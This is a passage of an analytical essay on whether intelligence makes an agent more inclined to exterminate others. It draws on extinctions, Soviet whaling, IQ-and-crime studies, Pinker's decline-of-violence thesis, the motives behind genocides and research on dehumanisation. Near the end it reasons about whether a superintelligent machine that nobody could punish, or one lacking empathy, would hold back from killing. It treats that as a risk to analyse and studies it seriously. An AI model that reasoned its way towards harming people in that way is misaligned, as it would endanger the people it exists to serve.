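Torres cites an estimate that species are now going extinct at about 100 times the natural rate. In most cases, nobody set out to destroy the species.

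Some species died out because people had a use for them. The naturalist Georg Steller described a giant sea cow in 1741, after he was shipwrecked on an island off Kamchatka. Fur hunters who later came to the area killed the animals for meat, and they seem to have killed the last one by 1768. The hunters didn't need the species to die out, and its extinction deprived them of a source of food.

Other species were merely in the way. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the coastal dunes of San Francisco until the city grew over them, and nobody has seen one since the early 1940s. The builders were much like Hawking's dam builder, except that they might have saved the butterfly by leaving a small reserve of dunes.

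People can also cause extinctions by accident. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo. It preyed on the island's native forest birds and wiped out most of the species, including the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else. The people who brought the snake gained nothing from the killing.

Deliberate eradication is rarer and much harder. Health workers ended smallpox by tracing outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus. The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. Scientists found that females usually mate only once, so governments released huge numbers of sterile males until the fly disappeared from North and Central America. It survived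 in South America, and since 2023 it has spread back through Central America into Mexico.

Both campaigns depended on detailed knowledge of the target and cooperation across borders, so intelligence contributed a great deal to these exterminations. The killing was far from needless, because smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. The killing of thylacines, which were striped marsupial predators, is harder to justify. The Tasmanian government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them to protect sheep, and the last known animal died in a zoo in 1936.

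### Soviet whaling

People sometimes kill on an enormous scale for almost no benefit, even to themselves. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, mostly between the late 1940s and the 1970s, and hid 178,726 of them from the International Whaling Commission. Two fleets killed 25,000 humpbacks in Antarctic waters in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because too few whales were left.

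Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* contrasts Soviet whaling with most environmental crime, which is rational in the sense that people make fortunes from things like rhino horn. The Soviet state had badly needed fats and oil after the Second World War, but the slaughter peaked long afterwards. The main cause was the planning system, in which officials set targets for gross output without regard to how many whales remained. Crews that met the target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary. The next year's target was often whatever they had just achieved, so crews that exceeded their target faced a higher one the next year, with fewer whales left to catch.

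In 1966, about 73 per cent of the Dalniy Vostok fleet's whale catch was illegal, and the fleet still missed its target. The next year, Moscow pressed the fleet for more baleen whales (which filter their food from the water) to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. The crews couldn't find enough elsewhere, so they killed 126 right whales, a protected species, in the Sea of Okhotsk. In 1968, inspectors with the fleet received two telegrams at once, one with an objection to the illegal catches and the other with a suggestion to add 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors issued warnings and fines, but when catches then fell short, the ministry told them to help meet the target.

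Nothing suggests that the whalers hated whales. They also knew the damage they were doing, since biologists with the fleets reported in 1962 that three humpback populations were "almost completely wiped out". Those who knew couldn't stop the killing because the people with the power to do so cared more about the plan. Intelligent people throughout the system kept maximising tonnage after it had stopped making sense even for the whaling industry.

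Some of those people did gain from it. The bonuses were real, and crew members who performed badly could lose unusually well-paid jobs. Internal reports recorded a "profit" for the new fleets until the end of the 1960s, although it is hard to know what that meant when the state set the prices. An older calculation found that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it would have, but Ivashchenko and Clapham reject this because it relied on the falsified catch figures.

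So the killing was useful to a harpooner who wanted a bonus, but the planners could easily have avoided it by paying the same bonuses for meeting a lower target. No whale species died out, but the right whales of the eastern North Pacific, estimated in 2011 to number about 30, may never recover.

### Protecting other species

Humans are also the only animals known to protect other species from extinction on purpose. In 1995 only 51 kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, were left. To protect them, conservationists killed all the predators on some islands, including every rat and stoat, and moved the birds there. There are now more than 200 kakapo.

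This counts against the view that intelligence simply makes a species more destructive, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes a species kind, because much conservation is self-interested. Norway passed a whale protection law in 1880 because fishermen feared that whaling was disrupting their catches. The 1946 whaling convention was meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. It failed at first because the whaling nations kept setting catch limits too high.

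Whaling policy also gives some idea of whether intelligence, wealth or values matter most. Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978 and soon became one of whaling's leading opponents, too quickly for a rise in intelligence to explain the change. Norway and Japan still hunt whales commercially, although both are rich and well educated. People's beliefs about what whales are for seem to explain the difference better than wealth or education does. Values may have changed more easily in Australia because it had little whaling left to give up, partly as a result of the Soviet fleets' catches.

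Wealth helps pay for rangers and reserves, but poorer countries sometimes do more. Bhutan's constitution requires at least 60 per cent of the country to remain forested, and Botswana has more elephants than any other country. Rich countries import beef, soy and palm oil from land that used to be forest.

Intelligence also makes it possible to protect species, because people can deliberately save a species only if they know it is in danger. But they also have to want to save it. The hunters who ate the last sea cows probably had no idea that the species was in danger, while the Soviet planners had been told and carried on.

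### Capacity and propensity in the record

The extinctions are strong evidence that intelligence increases the capacity to cause extinctions, if "intelligence" means the ability of whole societies rather than individuals. People 50,000 years ago had brains like ours but could not have wiped out an ocean's humpbacks or bred sterile flies by the million. The evidence from before our species is much weaker, because it depends largely on the disputed case of the African carnivores.

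It is harder to judge how inclined people are to kill. By the 1960s, whalers probably had the means to hunt several of the great whales to extinction. They didn't, perhaps only because crews tended to abandon a population once the remaining whales were too scarce to be worth the search. The years since the Commission agreed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 are better evidence. Many populations have grown again, which makes the whales easier to find, but most countries still don't hunt them. This suggests that people have become less inclined to kill whales even as they have become more able to.

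Many insects and plants, however, disappear when people clear a forest, and hardly anyone decides whether those species should live. Their losses are therefore little evidence of whether people have become more or less willing to kill. The number lost depends mainly on how much land people take.

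## Whether cleverer people and better-educated societies are less violent

Violence between people is better evidence of their willingness to kill than extinctions are, and it is easier to study. Courts record it, researchers survey people about it, and psychologists have tested the intelligence of many of the people who commit it. The people who score highest on these tests are, on average, among the least violent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence made people more inclined to kill.

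### IQ and violent crime

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades almost every man took an intelligence test at about 18, before military service. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. It counted homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson as violent crimes, but not sexual offences. The test was scored on a nine-point scale with an average of 5, where two points equal about 15 IQ points. Among the brothers in the study, men with no violent convictions averaged 5.2 and those with at least one averaged 3.8, a gap of about 10 IQ points. Those convicted of homicide averaged 3.6.

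Frisell and colleagues reported a coefficient of −0.19 for each point on the scale. It comes from a probit model, which uses a bell curve to turn scores into probabilities, so it isn't a percentage. Among full brothers, 6.6 per cent of whom had a violent conviction, the coefficient implies rates of roughly 11 per cent for men one standard deviation below average intelligence and 2.5 per cent for men one standard deviation above.

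More intelligent men may be less violent only because they had better childhoods. Adjusting for family income, the size of the home town and whether the mother was single hardly changed the coefficient, which became −0.18. But those three facts leave out most of what matters in a childhood, so the researchers also compared brothers. The coefficient was −0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and −0.10 for full brothers. A coefficient of −0.10 would shrink the gap from 11 versus 2.5 per cent to about 8 versus 4 per cent.

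Part of that drop comes from measurement error. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so errors in the test account for a larger share of the difference between them than between unrelated people. Frisell and colleagues calculated that these errors alone would have reduced the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.17 and −0.14. Family background therefore explains some of the link between intelligence and violence, but probably less than half. The rest may not be an effect of intelligence either, because brothers also differ in impulsiveness, and an impulsive boy may both do badly on tests and get into fights.

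The link is also weaker than the gap in averages might suggest. An older overview, *Intelligence and Crime*, gives a correlation of about −0.20 between IQ and criminal behaviour, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The psychologist Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, still ranks IQ alongside sex among the strongest predictors of crime, but this mainly shows that crime is hard to predict.

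### Getting caught, and crimes that need an office

Court records include only the offenders whom the police catch. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under questioning. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found in American survey data that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. The Swedish figures therefore probably exaggerate the link between lower intelligence and violence.

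Surveys that ask people about their own violence avoid this problem. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Are Less Violent*, describes a study by Louis Jacob and colleagues in which 16.3 per cent of people with IQs of 70–79 reported violent behaviour, compared with 2.9 per cent of those with IQs of 120–129. The link held after the researchers adjusted for childhood adversity, drug and alcohol use, and mental health. It would take a great deal of lying to produce a more than fivefold gap, although intelligent people may also be better at hiding their violence from interviewers.

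Some research suggests the opposite. Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, asked 465 people with very high IQs about eight violent crimes. They admitted to more of these crimes than a comparison group of 756 people did, and reported more arrests but fewer convictions. According to the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), they also admitted to more property and white-collar crime.

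But Oleson (2016) says the high-IQ group came from a high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons in the United States and Britain, and recruiting in prisons is bound to raise the group's crime rate. The eight "violent crimes" also included carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide. In Sweden, violent convictions became rarer all the way up the intelligence scale. But the top category covers about 4 per cent of men, so those figures can't rule out a reversal among the cleverest one in a thousand.

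The finding about white-collar crime is easier to believe. Falsifying a company's accounts requires a job with access to them, and intelligence helps people get such jobs. An intelligent person with few scruples can therefore do a lot of harm without violence. A court register also omits legal killing, so it won't include a general for ordering a bombardment or an engineer for designing the shells. The evidence on IQ and crime is mostly about fights, threats and robberies, and much of it concerns what Wrangham calls reactive aggression. This evidence has little bearing on planned killing by organisations, which is how most people die in wars.

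### Intelligence and psychopathy

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits, including callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsiveness, that people have to different degrees. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, with 46,784 participants. It found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole, so more psychopathic people are very slightly less intelligent on average.

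Intelligence had a correlation of −0.16 with the emotional part of psychopathy, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, but +0.14 with the interpersonal part, which includes superficial charm and manipulation. The positive correlation may not be reliable, because *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later analysis of 143 studies, found no relationship between intelligence and the interpersonal part. Its overall correlation for psychopathy was almost the same, at −0.075, and its correlations for narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold, calculating tendency to manipulate others) were close to zero. Both analyses found slightly lower intelligence among people who score high on the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy.

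Correlations this small suggest that high intelligence does little to prevent a lack of remorse in humans, though it doesn't cause one. Suppose that the top 5 per cent of scorers on a psychopathy scale count as highly psychopathic, and that IQ and psychopathy scores both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of −0.07, about 3.7 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 would be highly psychopathic.

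### Why clever players cooperate

Intelligence might also reduce violence by helping people see what they would lose by fighting. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used the following payoffs:

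| Outcome | Payoff to the player |
|---|---|
| The player defects while the other cooperates (T, the temptation) | 50 |
| Both cooperate (R, the reward) | 48 |
| Both defect (P, the punishment) | 25 |
| The player cooperates while the other defects (S, the sucker's payoff) | 12 |

In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting: 50 rather than 48 if the other player cooperates, and 25 rather than 12 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they earn 25 each, when they could have earned 48 each by cooperating.

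Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two players will meet again. One of them cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A partner who keeps cooperating earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ) on average. A partner who defects earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

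R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. If δ is 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, and steady cooperation earns 192 points, compared with 125 for betrayal.

Proto and colleagues tested the abstract reasoning of students at the University of Warwick. Two days later they split the students into higher- and lower-scoring groups to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, without explaining how they had chosen the groups. When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at the start. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones.

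The higher-scoring students didn't seem any nicer. When the researchers asked afterwards whether students had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good, higher- and lower-scoring groups gave similar answers. They differed mainly in how consistently they played. After a round in which both players had cooperated, lower-scoring students were more likely to defect, which gained them 2 points but spoiled a partnership worth much more. Higher-scoring students punished defectors at least as often as lower-scoring students did. In another game, which offered no short-term gain from betrayal, the two groups cooperated equally well.

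Students who scored high on agreeableness, which includes trust and altruism, cooperated more from the first round, but their advantage mostly disappeared as everyone gained experience. Intelligence, rather than agreeableness, seems to have kept cooperation going.

The cleverer students' cooperation depended on the circumstances. When Proto and colleagues reduced δ to 0.5, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one higher-scoring session. A δ of 0.5 is still far above the formula's 0.08, but the formula ignores the risk of meeting a partner who defects from the beginning. Cooperating with such a partner loses 13 points in the first round, whatever the value of δ. Finding a partner who cooperates gains an extra 67 points when δ is 0.75, but only 21 when it is 0.5. Cooperation is therefore a good bet in the longer game if at least 16 per cent of partners are cooperative, but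 in the shorter game only if at least 38 per cent are.

Prudence doesn't explain everything, though. Proto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Stephen Burks and colleagues, in which two players sent each other money in turn, and played only once. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, so the first player should send nothing. Yet people with higher IQs sent more when going first. When going second, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

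### When one side is far stronger

Both players in these games have equal power and can expect to meet again, but the formula also applies when their power is unequal. P is what a betrayer earns in later rounds, and it is low in the experiment because the victim retaliates. A weaker victim would do less damage, so P would be higher. If P rises from 25 to 40, the threshold for cooperation rises from 0.08 to 0.2. If P is 48, the betrayer earns as much after the betrayal as before it, and the threshold is 1, so betrayal is the better choice if there is any chance of the game ending. If P is higher still, because the stronger player can seize the victim's land, betrayal is always the better choice, however often the two would have met.

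A killer doesn't have to worry about retaliation from the victim, so a purely self-interested killer only has to consider whether the victim is worth more alive, for instance as a trading partner, than dead. More intelligence makes that calculation more accurate without making the victim more useful.

The cooperation among clever students depended partly on who they thought they were playing. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma, cleverer players trusted less able partners less, and cooperation fell. In a game where two players must settle on the same outcome but prefer different ones, cleverer players tried to force their own preference, at least when the payoffs were not very unequal. They may have expected less able partners to make mistakes. They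 had no more power than their partners, so this isn't evidence of the strong exploiting the weak.

A much stronger player could still have selfish reasons for restraint. Other powerful players might refuse to deal with a known betrayer. The stronger player might need the weaker one's labour, or be unsure how strong it is. These reasons can protect the weaker player while they last. No such reasons protected the moa from the Polynesians or Steller's sea cow from the fur hunters.

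### Pinker's argument about reason

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that whole societies have become less violent partly because people have become better at reasoning. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) credits the decline of violence to five forces: governments that punish violence, trade, the growing influence of women, greater familiarity with other people's lives, and what Pinker calls the escalator of reason. The argument about reason has four premises:

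1. The share of people who die violently has fallen over the centuries, and wars between major powers have almost stopped since 1945.
2. People became better at abstract reasoning during the twentieth century.
3. Abstract reasoning turns people against violence, because it helps them see beyond their own side's point of view and treat war as a problem to solve instead of a contest to win.
4. People and countries that reason better are less violent.

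Pinker concludes that better reasoning helped to reduce violence, especially in the second half of the twentieth century.

For the first premise, Pinker compares prehistoric sites, where about 15 per cent of skeletons suggest a violent death, with the twentieth century, when wars, genocides and man-made famines caused about 3 per cent of deaths. He also cites records showing that the homicide rate in western Europe fell to between a tenth and a fiftieth of its late medieval level.

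The second premise relies on the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ test scores of about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Test publishers regularly reset the average to 100, which hid the rise. An average person in 1910 would have scored about 70 by today's standards.

A score of 70 is close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability, and most people in 1910 obviously weren't disabled. The gains were largest on tests of completing patterns and classifying things, and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn attributes this to modern people having learned to think in abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a modern person says that both are mammals, whereas someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Pinker's argument depends only on better abstract reasoning, so these gains are enough for it. But it would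 be misleading to describe the Flynn effect as a thirty-point rise in people's general ability to achieve their goals.

The third premise raises the question of whether intelligence leads to moral insight, which needs separate treatment. To support the fourth, Pinker cites research on crime and cooperation similar to the studies above, and evidence that better-educated countries are less likely to have civil wars.

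### Whether violence has declined

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson rejects the estimate for prehistory. In *Pinker's List* (2013), he examined each archaeological site and found that some had only one violent death, others were listed twice, and the list favoured places already notorious for violence. A fairer sample would include the many prehistoric cemeteries with no sign of war. Defenders of the estimate point to high death rates in some small-scale societies that modern anthropologists have visited, although contact with colonists may have made those societies more violent. Ferguson's criticism barely weakens the argument about reason, because Pinker credits the earliest declines to governments rather than reason.

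Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb question the claim about war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). They analysed about two thousand years of wars and found that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. If wars on the scale of the Second World War came at random, once a century on average, any given eighty years would have a 45 per cent chance of passing without one. Pinker replies that the book discusses this problem and never claims that another great war is impossible. The declines in homicide, judicial torture and slavery also don't depend on the statistics of rare wars.

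In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared how often states used force against each other over the past two centuries with how many opportunities they had to do so, which is close to what propensity means here. The rate didn't fall until the Cold War ended, and the wars that broke out were as likely as ever to become very deadly. This is a serious problem for Pinker's claim about war, because the Flynn effect was under way for most of the twentieth century.

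In *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale, historians also argue that medieval crime figures are too patchy to support precise comparisons, and that Pinker plays down colonial violence and the harm done by prisons and forced labour. Pinker's supporters can reply that killings are easier to count than other harms, and that the fall in European homicide is too large for gaps in the records to explain. They have a good case on homicide, but a fall in homicide doesn't show that governments and empires also became less violent.

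Recent figures make the claim about war harder to defend. *UCDP* (2026), an announcement from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reports about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, the second-highest total for any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. There were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, and deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives a total of more than 255,000 from the same programme's data.

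244,600 deaths is about 3 for every 100,000 people in the world. The Second World War killed more than 400 per 100,000 in an average year. So the world is still far more peaceful than it was in the early 1940s, but it has become more violent since Pinker's book came out. This happened because a few governments and armed groups decided to fight, not because intelligence or schooling fell. The world has more educated people than ever.

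### Whether better reasoning caused the decline

Even if violence did decline, the timing fits the Flynn effect poorly. Most of the fall in European homicide happened before 1900, when nobody was measuring IQ. In the United States, the homicide rate doubled between 1960 and 1980 while test scores were rising. Both world wars also took place while scores were rising and education was expanding, and many organisers of the Holocaust had university degrees.

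Pinker answers that reason is only one of five forces. He attributes the early fall in homicide to stronger governments, and the American crime wave to cultural changes that weakened self-control. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the role of reason hard to test. If other forces can reduce violence without better reasoning, and can cancel out its effect when reasoning does improve, we can learn little from the overall trend about how much reasoning matters.

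The Swedish data give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that the coefficient for full brothers, −0.10, is entirely causal and applies to whole populations as well as to individuals. A rise of thirty IQ points, equivalent to four points on the Swedish scale, would then cut the share of men with a violent conviction by about half, for example from 12 to 6 per cent. That would be a large benefit, but both assumptions are generous. Intelligence may make a person less violent by helping them get a better job than someone else, and a whole population can't gain that advantage.

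*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, 2018) showed that Norwegian conscripts' IQ scores rose until the generation born in about 1975 and then began to fall. Norway has remained one of the safest countries in the world. The decline in scores was small, so this isn't decisive, but it suggests that a society's level of violence doesn't closely follow its IQ scores.

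The evidence for education is better. American states raised the school-leaving age at different times, for reasons that had little to do with how violent particular students were. In *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2004), Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used these changes to estimate that one extra year of average schooling reduces arrests for murder and assault by almost 30 per cent. Education therefore probably reduces violent crime. But school also keeps teenagers off the streets and raises their later wages, so the effect needn't come from better reasoning. Education may also reduce violent crime without making governments less likely to start wars.

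### What humans can reveal about other minds

The human evidence is a good reason to reject the claim that intelligence itself makes an agent violent. If it did, we would expect men with higher test scores to be more violent than their lower-scoring brothers raised in the same home, but they tend to be less violent.

It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would be peaceful. The people compared differ in intelligence but are alike in almost every other way. They all have human emotions, bodies that others can injure, and a long childhood spent depending on other people. The studies also cover a narrow range of intelligence, far below that of a superintelligence, since hardly anyone in them had an IQ above 160.

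Whether the pattern would extend to other minds depends on what causes it. Stewart-Williams lists the explanations that Jacob and colleagues suggest for why intelligent people are less violent: they do better at school and work, which gives them more stable lives, they are better at foreseeing the consequences of aggression, and they tend to have more self-control and empathy. A career discourages violence only in someone who wants a career. Foresight discourages violence when somebody can punish it, so a machine that nobody could punish would have less reason to hold back. Self-control helps prevent impulsive violence, but it can also help someone carry out a planned killing.

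Empathy would be the most reassuring of these if it came with intelligence in any kind of mind, but research on psychopathy suggests that the two are only loosely connected even in humans. People who lack remorse resemble a possible machine more closely than most people do, because they lack one of the usual restraints on violence. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which higher intelligence may go with more violence among people with psychopathic personalities, the reverse of the pattern in the general population.

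## Why people exterminate, and how much of it is self-interest

Extermination usually takes thousands of people. Most of them are not psychopaths, and they rarely all want the same thing. A president may be trying to stay in power while an official hopes for promotion and a villager wants a neighbour's field. Whether a machine would exterminate "as humans have" therefore depends on which human motives we mean.

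### What the killers wanted

Wanting someone else's land is the most plainly selfish motive. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873. Disease, hunger and forced labour caused many of the deaths, but settlers, militias and soldiers killed more than 9,000 people. The settlers gained farms and mining claims, and the state paid the militias.

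Ancient massacres did not necessarily share a motive. Around 5300 BCE, attackers killed five adults and four children from a group of early farmers who used the Els Trocs cave in the Spanish Pyrenees. In *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, Alt, Tejedor Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) suggest that the attackers may have been hunter-gatherers defending their territory or rival farmers who wanted the summer pasture. They also consider hatred of strangers, and conclude that there is not enough evidence to determine the motive.

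People also kill because of what they expect others to do later. By 1915 the Ottoman Empire had lost nearly all its land in Europe, and its leaders feared that the Armenians would help Russia and then break away. They organised deportations and massacres in which perhaps a million Armenians died, many of them women and children who lived far from the front. Local officials and Muslim refugees took many of the victims' houses, but the leaders lost the war and their empire.

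Status can matter for its own sake or as a means of controlling others. In 416 BC, Athens demanded that the neutral island of Melos submit. According to Thucydides, the Athenian envoys said that tolerating a defiant island would make Athens look weak to the cities it ruled. When Melos surrendered after a siege, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The massacre served Athens' reputation, but its empire lasted only another twelve years.

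Revenge is often mixed with fear. In 1804, after formerly enslaved people had defeated the French army in Haiti, their leader, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French residents. Between 3,000 and 5,000 people died, and Dessalines declared that he had avenged America. But a French general had proposed in 1802 to kill every Black adult in the mountains, so Haitians also had good reason to worry that the residents would help France invade again.

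Many people who do the killing have no quarrel with the victims. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of just under 500 German reserve policemen who shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland. Before the shooting, their commander offered to excuse the older men. Only about a dozen accepted at once, though others dropped out later. The men didn't face serious punishment for refusing, but they didn't want to look weak or leave the shooting to their comrades. One lieutenant who refused said afterwards that he had a business to go back to and didn't need a promotion, unlike the younger career officers.

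Killers may also believe that they are doing their duty. In October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told its officers that they had a moral right and a duty to their people to kill the Jews, but no right to take even a cigarette for themselves. SS men did steal constantly, and the German state seized most of the victims' property. But the regime kept killing even when this harmed its war effort. A month after the speech, SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers around Lublin in two days, including many from workshops that supplied the German army. Revolts at other camps had alarmed Himmler, but a government that cared only about winning the war would have had no reason to persecute these people in the first place.

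### Mass killing as a leaders' strategy

Different people hold these motives, and scholars disagree about whose matter most. *Final Solutions* (Valentino, 2004) argues that leaders' motives matter most. The book defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, and concentrates on three types: communist mass killings, as in Cambodia; ethnic genocides, as in Rwanda; and campaigns against guerrillas, as in Guatemala.

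Valentino argues that mass killing is a brutal political or military strategy. A small group of powerful leaders usually starts it, often without the active support of the wider society. Ethnic hatred and undemocratic government contribute much less than people commonly assume, since many societies have both for generations without a genocide. The theory fits wars against guerrillas especially well. An army that can't find fighters hidden among villagers may attack the villagers instead, since they supply the fighters with food and recruits. Valentino concludes that prevention should focus on disarming the leaders and removing them from power.

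Rwanda is a difficult case for the claim about public support. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates in *The Order of Genocide* (2006) that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing in 1994, or about one in six Hutu men. But he interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that pressure from other Hutus and fear of the advancing rebels had influenced them more than long-standing hatred. So leaders and local organisers still mattered a great deal, even though they recruited so many killers.

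A larger gap in the strategic theory is that it explains why leaders chose killing as a means, but not why they had the goals it served. The Ottoman leaders wanted to keep their territory, as almost any government would. The Nazis wanted an empire without Jews, and only their ideology made that seem worth having.

### Killing that feels right

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the person committing it feels it is right or even obligatory. They describe four motives that people use to regulate their relationships: keeping the group united and pure, maintaining a hierarchy, getting even, and giving people what they deserve. All four occur in genocides, where killers may claim to be cleansing the nation, obeying a rightful leader, repaying an old massacre or punishing traitors.

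The belief that victims are guilty explains some behaviour that greed does not, such as humiliating them, holding show trials and making them confess. These acts make sense as punishment, which means little unless the victims understand what it is for.

But people who have killed for gain have reason to say they acted morally. Settlers in California often described raids on Native villages as punishment for stolen cattle, but the raids also cleared land the settlers wanted. It is therefore hard to tell from what killers say whether a moral belief caused the violence or only excused it.

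We can't put a percentage on how much extermination is self-interested. The Californian killings were mostly selfish and the Holocaust mostly was not, although plenty of people profited from it. Cases like Rwanda fall in between. Politicians there were protecting their positions, some villagers wanted land or cattle, and others joined in because armed neighbours told them to. Selfishness often makes people willing to take part in a killing that others began for another reason.

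### Experiments on dehumanisation

Many scholars have thought that dehumanisation, or regarding people as less than human, makes mass killing possible. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested whether this is true of both instrumental and moral violence. Instrumental violence harms someone to achieve another goal. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them* gives the example of shooting someone to steal their money. Moral violence harms people because the attacker thinks they deserve it.

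Rai and colleagues treated dehumanisation as a failure to recognise someone's mind. They asked Americans recruited online how capable various people and animals were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating. In a survey of 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). Seeing less of a mind in murderers and enemy soldiers wasn't correlated with support for executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers in war (−0.01). The researchers found the same difference when they asked 101 people about drone strikes. People who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept strikes that killed them as a side effect, but support for killing terrorists didn't depend on how human the terrorists seemed.

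The third experiment asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some were told only that he was a man, and others that he was called John and was ambitious and imaginative but insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to hurt him for money was 4.64 when he was anonymous and 3.90 when he was John. Willingness to punish him hardly changed (4.04 and 4.13). However, the difference between the description's effects in the two cases was not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.086).

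In the last two experiments, people imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 rated the stranger as less human than people who imagined no harm did, while those who imagined doing it to punish an evil man did not. When the stranger was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind, people who imagined punishing him rated him as more human. This fits the idea that people want the target of a punishment to understand it.

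A pinprick is far less serious than genocide, but at least one of the results has been replicated. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central finding from each of 26 papers and succeeded with only 14. For the dehumanisation paper, they used 855 participants, compared with 182 in the original. FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this replication as successful, though that doesn't confirm the paper's other findings.

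Later research contradicts the claim that dehumanisation does not contribute to moral violence. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, combined studies with 128,022 participants in total. People who openly denied a group's humanity supported violence against it more, even when the analysis controlled for how much they disliked it. The relationship was strongest for wartime enemies and people who had broken moral rules, the targets for whom Rai and colleagues found no effect.

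Much of the disagreement comes from using "dehumanization" both for seeing a group as less evolved or like animals and for overlooking its members' minds. Landry and colleagues mostly studied the first. Someone can call an enemy vermin and still believe that he plans, suffers and deserves to suffer. Devout Nazis knew that Jews were biologically human but thought they lacked the moral qualities of "true" humans. Seeing a group as depraved can make violence against it feel like a duty, while overlooking its members' minds makes it easier not to care what happens to them. Both lines of research measure support for violence rather than violence itself.

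Dehumanisation may also come after the violence, as a way for killers to live with what they have done, but the evidence for this is mixed. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, told British participants that people like them were responsible for climate change harming residents of Lagos, or for harm to workers in the fashion industry. In three studies, feeling responsible didn't lead participants to see the victims as having fewer distinctively human emotions.

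Dehumanisation seems to weaken the sympathy that would otherwise hold people back, at least when they kill as a means to some other end. It doesn't supply the reason to kill. An agent that had no sympathy to begin with could kill for gain without dehumanising anyone.

### What educated people did

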